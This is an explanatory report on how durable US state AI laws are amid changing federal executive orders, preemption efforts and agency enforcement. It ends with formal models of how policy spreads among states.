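# Will state AI rules last when federal AI policy changes with each administration?

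## How power over AI is divided between Washington and the states, and what "stable" means

In the United States, both the federal government and the fifty states can pass laws on artificial intelligence, but Congress has passed few. In *States Forging Ahead with New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (March 2026), the law firm Loeb & Loeb found one major federal statute specifically about AI, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made images. The firm also found that 44 states had at least one AI law, on subjects including chatbots, hiring software and the training of the most powerful models.

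Most federal AI policy has come from presidents. Joe Biden signed an order on AI safety in 2023. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, and that December he signed an order directed against state AI laws. Policy could change again soon, since Democrats are set to hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027, as Smith noted in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). Whether state AI laws last through these changes depends first on what kind of legal act each government has used and who can undo it.

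### From executive order to statute

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. Its legal force comes from the president's constitutional powers or from powers delegated by Congress, and any later president can revoke it without a vote in Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) traces one such order through four presidencies. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush told federal contractors to notify their employees that the law did not require them to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009. Each reversal came within about a month of an inauguration. An order can also fail to achieve its aim while it is in force. Obama ordered the closure of the Guantánamo Bay detention facility in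 his first week, and it was still open in 2024.

Agency guidance is almost as easy to undo. In guidance, an agency explains how it reads a law or plans to use its powers, without creating new duties. An agency can usually withdraw guidance without consulting the public, and a new president can order executive agencies to do so on the first day. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 in July 2026 to seek comment on one such document, a policy statement about when federal law overrides state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If the commission adopts the statement, a later majority of commissioners could drop it.

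Changes in enforcement are less visible. A prosecutor or agency can change which cases it brings from one month to the next, usually without publishing anything, so a rule's practical effect can change while its text stays the same. Congress can get a similar result by forbidding an agency to spend money on enforcing a rule. Such a ban leaves the rule legally in effect and typically lasts a single fiscal year, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024) explains. In California, New York and Colorado, the state attorney general, an elected official, makes the enforcement choices for AI statutes.

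A formal regulation, which is a rule with the force of law that an agency issues under authority from Congress, is harder to change. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires the agency to publish a proposal, take and consider public comments, publish the final rule, and then wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. The act counts repeal as rulemaking, so an administration that wants to repeal its predecessor's regulation has to repeat the procedure. That usually takes many months, and opponents can then sue.

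A new administration can move faster by freezing rules that the previous one had not finished. Every recent president who took over from the other party, from Ronald Reagan to Biden, did this in his first days. Congress can also pass a resolution to strike down a recently finished rule under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law with a fast-track procedure in the Senate. If the president signs the resolution, the agency may not issue a rule that is substantially the same.

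The second Trump administration has relied on a different shortcut, the exceptions that let an agency skip public comment. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, in which about 31% of the final rules issued between January 20 and July 31, 2025 had no comment period. The act exempts some kinds of rule, so we can't tell from that figure how many of the rules were improper. Courts do enforce limits on the exceptions. In 2026 a federal district court in Washington threw out parts of a Justice Department rule on immigration appeals because the department had wrongly bypassed comment, and the government appealed. Hart-Curran and Kranz worry that a rule issued without comment can take effect, and change what companies do, well before a judge reviews it.

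Federal statutes are the hardest to undo because repealing one takes a vote of both houses of Congress and either the president's signature or enough votes to overcome a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. On that basis, Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, estimated before the 2026 midterms that Republicans would need seven Democratic senators to override state AI laws through the ordinary legislative process (Bullock 2025, in *AI Federalism*).

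State statutes follow the same pattern. The legislature passes them and the governor signs them. The president has no part in this, but the state's own lawmakers can still change the law. Where one party holds the governorship and both legislative chambers (a "trifecta"), a state can rewrite its AI law in a single session, including in response to federal pressure that has no legal force.

### What can displace a state law

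A state does not need federal permission to regulate AI. Its authority comes from what courts call the police power, the general power to govern for the health, safety and welfare of its residents. When Trump revoked Biden's order, no state statute lost force, because none depended on the order. Some of the order's ideas had already entered state law by then. US state bills on the most capable models often define which models they cover by the amount of computation used in training. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces that measure to Biden's order, and the measure remains in force in the states.

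The same reasoning applies to orders hostile to state law. Trump's order of December 2025 told federal officials to sue states, withhold grants and look for ways to override state AI laws. Bullock (2025) writes in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the order itself "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) reaches the same conclusion, because neither the Constitution nor Congress has given the president that power. A future president who revokes the December order would therefore not restore any state law, since the order removed none.

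Only valid federal law can displace state law. This is called preemption, and it rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Preemption can happen in three ways.

1. Congress passes a statute that overrides state law, either in so many words or by implication. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for members of Congress, describe the purpose of Congress as the courts' main guide in both cases.
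2. An agency issues a regulation that overrides state law. This works only if Congress gave the agency authority over the subject, and on AI that authority is thin. In a January 2026 presentation to a Vermont House committee, Sehgal (2026), in *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, advised that Congress had given the Federal Communications Commission no clear power over AI development, and that the FTC's power over deceptive practices probably did not override state AI laws.
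3. A court finds that the state law breaks the Constitution itself, for example because it favours in-state companies over their competitors elsewhere.

The third route is not preemption in the strict sense, but the effect on the state is much the same.

When federal law preempts a state statute, the statute stays on the books, but the state cannot enforce it. If Congress later repeals the federal law, the state can generally start enforcing the statute again.

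An executive order can still discourage state legislators from passing AI laws, and a threat to federal grants can do more. Bullock thought the grant provisions of the December order were most likely to affect state lawmaking. He cited an argument by two conservative analysts that smaller, rural states need the federal broadband money at stake (from BEAD, a $42.45 billion grant programme), whereas California and New York can afford to forgo it. If that is right, an order with no legal power over state statutes could lead states to pass fewer of them, especially smaller, rural states.

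### Floors and ceilings

When Congress overrides state law, it matters a great deal whether it blocks state rules that are stricter than the federal standard or only those that are weaker. Suppose a state requires AI developers to report a serious accident within two days, and the federal standard gives them longer. The state's deadline survives only if Congress allows stricter state rules.

If Congress passes a law that requires a report within ten days and lets states require more, the federal rule is a minimum, which is called floor preemption. The two-day state rule stands, but a developer covered by a neighbouring state's thirty-day rule must now report within ten days. Under ceiling preemption, the federal rule is a maximum. If Congress bars states from demanding a report sooner than ten days, the two-day rule no longer applies.

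Congress can set a ceiling on state rules without writing a federal rule of its own. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services while cutting back federal control of the same things. As Bullock points out, it left alone state laws on lost luggage, airport zoning and much else to do with aircraft. The moratorium on state AI laws that Republicans tried to pass in 2025 would also have limited states without adding federal rules, but it was far broader. The early House version would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law specific to AI for ten years. The Senate struck the moratorium from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, and Congress later left similar language out of the annual defence bill, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025).

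The choice between floor and ceiling is still being debated in the main bill now before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that a June 2026 draft of their wider framework would have overridden state laws for three years. In July a summary from Trahan's office (2026) described a bar on states placing "new substantive obligations" on developers over catastrophic risk, which works as a ceiling. By November Trahan was calling for a floor.

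Floors are harder to write than the accident example suggests. Two days is plainly stricter than ten, but it is much less clear whether a state law that requires a yearly outside audit is stricter than a federal law that requires detailed public disclosure and no audit. Broadband Breakfast raised the practical question of who decides whether a state law is "more protective." If a federal agency decides, a floor could tighten or loosen with each administration, which would bring back some of the instability that a statute is supposed to remove.

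### Four meanings of "stable"

A state AI law can be stable in four senses, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

In the least demanding sense, a law is stable if it stays on the books, meaning the legislature has not repealed it and no court has struck it down. This is easy to check, but it can be overrated, because a legislature can keep a statute on the same subject while replacing a duty to test a system with a duty to post a notice. So it also matters whether the law keeps its main duties, meaning the main things it requires companies to do. Durability is the length of time a rule stays in force with those duties intact.

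Stability also depends on enforcement. A law can stay on the books while its start date is repeatedly delayed or the attorney general has no staff to apply it. The signs of enforcement are investigations, penalties, and companies filing what the law requires.

The last meaning of "stable" is convergence, which describes the states as a group. State laws converge when their content becomes more alike over time, even if every state ends up with the same weak rule.

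Colorado shows how much these meanings can differ. In 2024 it passed the first broad state law against "algorithmic discrimination", unfair treatment by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Lawmakers moved its start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement built around notices to the people affected. EPIC, a privacy group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado had an AI statute on its books throughout, but nobody ever enforced the original duties. Most of the argument over whether Colorado's law "survived" is about which meaning to use.

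Convergence among state frontier laws, which cover developers of the most capable models, is hard to interpret. CSIS compared several state bills and found that all of them required developers to write a safety framework, publish it (sometimes with redactions), assess the model's risks, and reduce them. New York's RAISE Act originally required outside evaluation as well, but the requirement was removed before the governor signed it. California added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before final passage, so the enacted law only requires developers to say whether they used an outside evaluator. Dropping the stricter rule made the two states' laws more alike. Illinois then included mandatory outside evaluation in its own bill, SB 315, which made the three states less alike, with Illinois's bill the strictest.

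### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- **October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI safety.
- **September 2024:** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill.
- **January 2025:** Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **July 2025:** The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium on state AI laws.
- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **December 11, 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws.
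- **December 2025:** New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act.
- **May 14, 2026:** Colorado replaces its 2024 AI Act.
- **July 23, 2026:** Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act.
- **November 2026:** Democrats win both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections.

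## Executive orders and agency enforcement since 2023

### What Order 14110 required, and what outlived it

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Researchers at Stanford University counted about 150 tasks in it, assigned to more than 50 federal bodies. Most concerned the government's own conduct. Agencies had to appoint chief AI officers, check the software they used in decisions about people, and write guidance for outsiders, such as landlords who screen tenants with software.

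Only a small part of Biden's order bound private companies. That part relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Any developer that used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its protections against theft of the model, and its safety test results. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* describes these as testing and reporting requirements, but a developer did not have to pass a test or wait for approval before releasing a model. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finished it when Biden left office.

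Donald Trump revoked Biden's Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. That ended Biden's instructions to agencies, but not the offices, memos and agreements they had already created under the order. Three days later, Trump issued Order 14179, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces. It directed his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110 and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with Trump's policy of removing barriers to AI development.

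The reporting duty ended, and the quarterly rule never became final. But when the White House budget office replaced Biden's memo on government use of AI with its own in April 2025, it kept the chief AI officers and extra testing for the riskiest uses, now labelled "high-impact AI". The Commerce Department had set up the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it towards national security risks and foreign models. It continued to test models that companies volunteered. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had all submitted models to the centre before June 2026.

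None of the federal AI measures that survived the change of administration required private companies to do anything, and the new administration could use each of them for its own purposes.

### From deregulation to a campaign against state laws

Order 14179 set a goal and asked for a plan, but did not mention state law. The White House published the plan in July 2025 as America's AI Action Plan. It recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funding, though it also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, the White House science office asked the public in September 2025 which federal rules held AI back, and in December Trump signed Order 14365, which linked a review of state AI laws to federal grant policy.

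That order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gives several agencies separate jobs. The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. Trump suggested suing on the grounds that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it, but he also allowed any other ground the attorney general thought sound.

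The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identified the "onerous" ones. These had to include, at a minimum, laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The first category is aimed at rules against algorithmic discrimination, since Trump claimed in the same order that Colorado's law might force models to produce false results. The second could reach the frontier laws because they work mainly through disclosure. A leaked November draft had criticised California's SB 53 directly, but the White House removed that paragraph before the signing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* (2025).

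Commerce also had to issue a notice barring states with laws on its list from receiving BEAD's "non-deployment" money, the funds left after a state pays for its broadband construction. Broadband Breakfast put these funds at more than $21 billion, about half of the programme. The notice could go only as far as federal law allowed, and some advocates argued that the statute behind BEAD entitles states to keep the money.

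Another clause required every agency to consider putting conditions on its discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could keep it and still qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period.

Trump also directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. He directed the FTC's chairman to issue a statement on when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws about truthful AI outputs.

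The order also exempts child safety, data centres and computing infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI, but only from the legislative proposal that Trump's advisers were to write for Congress. The exemptions do not limit the Task Force, the Commerce list or the grant conditions, so the Justice Department could sue over a state's child safety law without departing from the order.

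### What the agencies delivered

Nearly a year later, the administration had finished little of this.

| Instruction in Order 14365 | Due | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justice Department sets up the Task Force | January 10, 2026 | Set up on January 9 |
| Commerce names "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | Not published as of June 22 |
| Commerce issues the BEAD notice | March 11, 2026 | Not published as of June 22 |
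| FTC issues its policy statement | March 11, 2026 | Proposal put out for comment on July 1 |
| FCC opens a disclosure proceeding | 90 days after the Commerce list | Deadline had not started to run by June 22 |
| White House advisers draft legislation | No date | Four-page framework on March 20 |

Both the BEAD condition and the FCC's deadline depend on the Commerce list, but sources disagree about it. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* reports that the department published the list on its due date, March 11, and named four laws: the Colorado AI Act, California's SB 53 and its law on disclosing training data, and New York's RAISE Act.

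The wiki's claim that Commerce has published its list of state laws is almost certainly wrong. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that Commerce had neither completed nor announced the evaluation. A White House official told Axios to expect more progress in the coming weeks and months, which would be an odd reply if the list had been out for six weeks. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal group that favours free enterprise, wrote in June that Commerce had yet to publish either the list or the BEAD notice. Broadband Breakfast's review of the year, published on November 29, named an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed FTC statement as the main federal attempts to override state AI laws, and did not mention a Commerce list. Observers could have guessed the four laws the wiki names, and the Institute for Law & AI had presumed in its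 commentary on the order that Colorado's would be included. Someone may have written up a forecast as an event.

The Task Force was set up on time. The attorney general chairs it, the associate attorney general is vice chair, and its members come from the Solicitor General's office and the Civil Division, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The firm expected a slow process in which Commerce would refer a law to the Task Force, the Justice Department would sue, and a court would then have to block the law. In practice, the department skipped the referral. It challenged Colorado's AI Act in court in the spring, before any Commerce list existed, as the order allowed, and Colorado replaced the act before any judge ruled. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the Task Force would win a ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

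Axios reported that the White House was also calling legislators in Republican-led states to get AI bills changed. Calls like these may have had more effect than the missed deadlines suggest, but they produce no federal document that would show how much.

### A change of course without a change of president

Federal policy also changed during 2026 under the same president. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit serious software flaws by itself. According to an analysis on the legal news site Mondaq, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber changed the administration's view of how closely government should be involved with the most capable models.

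Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. The version he signed on June 2 reduced the government's access to developers' new models from 90 days to 30.

Trump's Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers may then voluntarily let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that this section may not be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

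Biden and Trump both ended up with a federal scheme for the most capable models. Biden's covered models by the amount of computation used in training and required companies to report, while Trump's covers them by tested ability and asks companies to give access voluntarily. A company that had built its compliance around Biden's scheme would have had to start again under Trump's, but the computing thresholds in state frontier laws did not change.

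Ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department took much more forceful action, requiring Anthropic to get an export licence before any foreign person could use its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement, set out in a letter Lutnick signed on June 12, covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter came after a company warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

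Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It had reviewed one demonstration, which found a few minor flaws that were already known, and it said other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. The company supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to be based on a statute with a clear process.

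On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records that he withdrew the controls on both models four days later. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted.

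The episode lasted 18 days, and its legal basis was doubtful from the start. Mayer Brown points out that the department had advised industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software does not count as an export, and that a bill to give the department power over remote access was still pending in Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive thrown out. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the letter and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026).

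None of this breached the June 2 order, because its clause against licensing limited only the section containing it, and Lutnick relied on an export control statute. But it shows how little companies can rely on an executive order. Within a month, the most advanced publicly available AI models in the United States went from a voluntary scheme to a compulsory licence and back, without a vote in Congress, a public comment period or an election.

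Trump reorganised the policy again in October, when he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members alongside Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In November the Justice Department set up a second AI task force, which coordinates criminal and civil cases over AI misuse and is the department's main link to the new body (Dille, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, 2026). The department's first AI task force was set up to sue states over their AI laws.

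### What federal regulators stopped doing

Federal agencies also changed which AI cases they would bring under older laws. The FTC had been active under Biden. In December 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after the company's system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. In September 2024 it announced several AI cases, including one against Rytr, whose writing assistant could generate customer reviews from a few words of input. The commission alleged that these reviews contained details the user had not supplied, and that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. Rytr agreed to stop selling the review feature, without admitting fault.

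The two Republican commissioners dissented from the Rytr order, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman in January 2025. The AI Action Plan then called for a review of past FTC orders that might burden AI development. In December 2025, about a year after the Rytr order became final, the commission reopened it and set it aside by a vote of 2 to 0. It found that the original complaint had not met the legal standard, because Rytr had only supplied a tool that others might misuse.

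The FTC dropped the theory that a company can be liable for selling a tool that makes deception easy. But it kept suing companies that made false claims about their own AI products, and in September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they protect children who talk to companion chatbots.

The retreat was broader on discrimination. The doctrine of disparate impact can make an employer or lender liable for a neutral-looking practice that excludes one group far more than others without good reason, even if nobody intended it. The doctrine is especially important for AI because a model that learns from past decisions can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. In April 2025 Trump signed Order 14281, which told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest priority. He also asked the attorney general to determine whether federal law preempts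 state disparate-impact rules. Eight months later, he directed a similar challenge at state AI laws.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal laws against job discrimination, had already taken down its guidance on hiring software in January 2025. That month Trump dismissed two of its Democratic commissioners, which left it without enough members to make major decisions until October. In September it moved to close its pending disparate-impact charges. It could still bring cases over deliberate exclusion, like the one it settled in 2023 with iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software automatically rejected older applicants.

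The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) regulates lenders, which were among the first heavy users of scoring models. In February 2025 its acting head told staff to stop nearly all work. In May the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice, and in November it proposed a rule that would end disparate-impact liability under the main federal law on credit discrimination.

Trump could not change the statutes themselves. Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, and workers can still sue. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed an age discrimination case over Workday's applicant-screening software to proceed as a nationwide collective action. A later administration could resume enforcement without new legislation, but it could not easily revive cases whose filing deadlines had passed.

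### Whether state attorneys general filled the gap

Every state has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, and most also have their own civil rights laws. These laws apply to AI just as they apply to anything else a company sells or uses. The attorneys general of Massachusetts, New Jersey and California published notices to that effect between April 2024 and January 2025.

In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' records for at least four Texas hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and Paxton's office alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to disclose how it calculates such figures and to warn customers about harmful uses. Paxton, a Republican, acted under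 an existing consumer law while Biden was still president, so the case was not a response to the later federal withdrawal.

In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over its automated lending decisions. Her office alleged that Earnest had scored applicants partly on the average loan default rate at their college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and had never tested its models for such effects. Earnest denied the allegations but agreed to test its models and oversee them more closely. Campbell relied on disparate impact, the theory that a practice can be illegal because of its discriminatory effects even if no one intended them. Less than three months earlier, Trump had told federal agencies to set that theory aside, and a federal settlement based on it had become very unlikely.

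Most of the larger state cases have been about chatbots and children. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, partly over its My AI chatbot, and Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. On October 14, 2026, eight attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists the states as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and notes that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. According to *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the core claim is that OpenAI broke state laws on unfair and deceptive practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing safety testing. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT's Safety* (Nagle, 2026) reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of concealing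 risks to public safety.

Seven of those eight attorneys general are Republicans, so state enforcement against AI companies does not depend on opposition to the president. Enforcement under general laws also looks safer from preemption than AI-specific statutes. Even House members who support Order 14365 wrote, in a letter posted by the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, that general laws already protect consumers from many AI risks. The FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable state law in place.

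But the states have mostly been active where federal regulators still are. The FTC still pursues deceptive claims and is examining chatbots. On discrimination, where the federal retreat went furthest, the clearest state case is Earnest, a settlement by one state that does little for applicants in the other 49. General law also works mainly after the fact. An attorney general can punish a company for calling an untested model safe, but usually can't require the tests without an AI statute.

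States can sometimes enforce federal law too. *State Attorneys General Can Enforce Federal Laws the Executive Branch Won't* (Noll, 2026) describes attorneys general using antitrust law against corporations in response to federal inaction. States can do this only where Congress has given them the right to sue, and it depends on officials who also face elections. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). Attorneys general have the most experience enforcing general law against AI companies, and this group evidently does not think that law is enough.

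## Formal models of how state laws spread and when they converge

Whether new AI laws spread among the states depends on how legislators respond to one another and to the federal government. Political scientists and economists have modelled these responses for decades. They didn't design the models for AI, but the models make fairly definite, sometimes conflicting predictions about what happens when federal policy reverses.

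Policy diffusion occurs when one government's adoption of a policy changes the chance that others adopt it. Gilardi (2016) distinguishes it from convergence. If a state responds to its neighbour's strict AI law with a deliberately loose one, that is diffusion without convergence. Fifty legislatures could also converge on near-identical laws without influencing one another.

### Four mechanisms

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, distinguish learning, competition, imitation and coercion. They studied cities, but their definitions also apply to states if "the state" means its legislators and governor.

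**Learning** means that legislators adopt a law after seeing that it worked elsewhere. A federal reversal does not change whether a state's law worked, so learning predicts that successful laws keep spreading whoever is president. But legislators can't see whether a law works until it takes effect. Colorado's original AI duties never did, so other states could see how the law hurt its sponsors politically but not whether it reduced discrimination.

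Under **competition**, legislators are less likely to pass a law that would send business to neighbouring states, and more likely to pass one that is worth more when neighbours have it too. A binding federal minimum reduces the cost disadvantage of a strict state, so removing it should make legislators more cautious. Biden's order imposed very little on private companies, so revoking it should have had little effect through competition.

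**Imitation** is copying to resemble an admired government. Shipan and Volden expect small cities to copy their nearest larger neighbour, and the equivalent for AI rules would be smaller states copying California or New York. A federal reversal affects imitation only if it changes whom legislators admire, for instance if a president's attack on California's law makes it embarrassing for Republicans to copy.

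**Coercion** is pressure from a higher level of government. The federal government pushed states into lower speed limits and higher drinking ages by threatening their highway money, and the BEAD conditions in Trump's December 2025 order work the same way. Preemption is the strongest form of coercion. Under this model, states should pass fewer new laws while the pressure lasts and more again when it ends.

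A single condition shows how such pressure acts on a legislature. Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking ‘Galton’s Problem’ Seriously*, developed it, and Adam (2016), in *Simulating policy diffusion through learning*, restates it. In simplified form, legislators try to change a policy when

G > C / p

where G is what they gain from the new policy compared with the current one, C is the political cost of trying, and p is the chance that the attempt succeeds.

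Suppose a state AI bill has G = 6, C = 3 and p = 0.6. Legislators go ahead because the gain of 6 exceeds the hurdle C / p, which is 5. If Washington then threatens to withhold grants worth 2 for as long as the law stands, the gain falls to 4 and they drop the bill. Now suppose they had passed the law before the threat. Repeal is also a policy change, and if it has the same C and p as passage, its hurdle is also 5. Legislators would then repeal the law only if the lost grants exceeded 11, the sum of this hurdle and the gain of 6 they would give up.

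A threat worth a little over 1 prevents this law, while removing it once passed takes a threat worth more than 11. The numbers are invented, but the asymmetry follows from the condition. Federal pressure should therefore show up mainly as bills that never pass, which are much harder to count than repeals. In a state with a trifecta, p is close to 1, which lowers the hurdle in both directions, so laws there should be easier to pass and to undo.

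### Similar laws without copying

*A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) shows that a cluster of similar state laws can arise without states copying one another.

In their model, every policy has an ideological position that everybody knows. Nobody knows how effective a new policy is until a state tries it. In the first of two periods, each state keeps its old policy or tries the new one. In the second, it can keep the new policy or go back. In one version of the model, states learn only from their own experience, and in the other they also learn from each other's.

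In a simple example, let d measure how strongly a state's leaders prefer the new policy ideologically, from −1 to 1. Suppose the policy's practical benefit per period is equally likely to be 0.6 or −0.6. Leaders with d above 0.6 will adopt the policy and keep it even if it fails, and those with d below −0.6 will never want it. Evidence about whether the policy works can affect only the decisions of leaders in between.

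A mildly reluctant state with d = −0.1 that learns only from its own experience loses 0.1 on average by trying the policy in the first period. In the second period, there is a 50% chance that the policy has worked and is worth 0.5 to the state; otherwise the state reverts and gets 0. The expected total is −0.1 + 0.25 = 0.15, so the state tries the policy. Any such state with d above −0.2 would do the same.

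If the state can watch another that is certain to try the policy, waiting brings no loss in the first period and the same expected value of 0.25 in the second. That is more than the 0.15 it expects from trying the policy itself, so it waits, as does every state with d below 0. Wikisum's *Volden, Ting, and Carpenter*, a set of graduate students' notes on the paper, gives the general result that states experiment over a narrower ideological range when they can learn from each other.

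Maps of state laws are hard to interpret because states can legislate at about the same time without learning from one another. If a president revokes the federal order on a subject, for example, ten states with similar politics may all legislate within a couple of years, each for its own reasons. *Innovation Choices and Diffusion Patterns* (McCann, 2014) lists the patterns that can arise with no learning at all, including leaders and laggards, clusters of neighbouring or like-minded states, and the S-shaped curve in which adoptions start slowly, speed up and level off. The fact that 44 states have AI laws is therefore weak evidence that any of them learned from another.

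McCann also sets out what only learning would produce:

- States are more likely to adopt a policy after it has succeeded elsewhere.
- Success matters more to ideologically moderate states than to extreme ones.
- Moderate states become more likely to adopt a policy the longer other moderates keep it.
- States that abandon a policy cluster by similarity rather than by date.

Adam tested the problem by simulating 49 states on a seven-by-seven grid. Each state chose between two policies, one better than the other, over ten rounds. In one version states relied on their own experience, and in the other they gave more weight to their neighbours'. The results supported the warning that clusters can be misleading. Adam proposes looking instead for reversals under political stability, where the same government adopts a policy and then drops it. One of his examples is Bavaria, where a conservative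 coalition introduced university tuition fees and later abolished them.

Colorado fits that description, since Polis signed both the 2024 AI act and its replacement. But the Justice Department challenged the act in court between the two signings, so coercion could explain the reversal as well as learning could.

### Why like-minded states may diverge

Waiting for another state to go first is a form of free-riding. In *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2013; journal version 2015), Callander and Harstad study what happens when states can also choose what kind of policy to try. Their basic model has two states, A and B, whose preferred policies lie a distance h apart on a line.

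1. Each state chooses where on the line to put its policy.
2. Each decides whether to experiment. An experiment costs k and succeeds with probability p, and success makes that policy worth 1 more.
3. Both see the results. Each then adopts either its own policy or the other state's.

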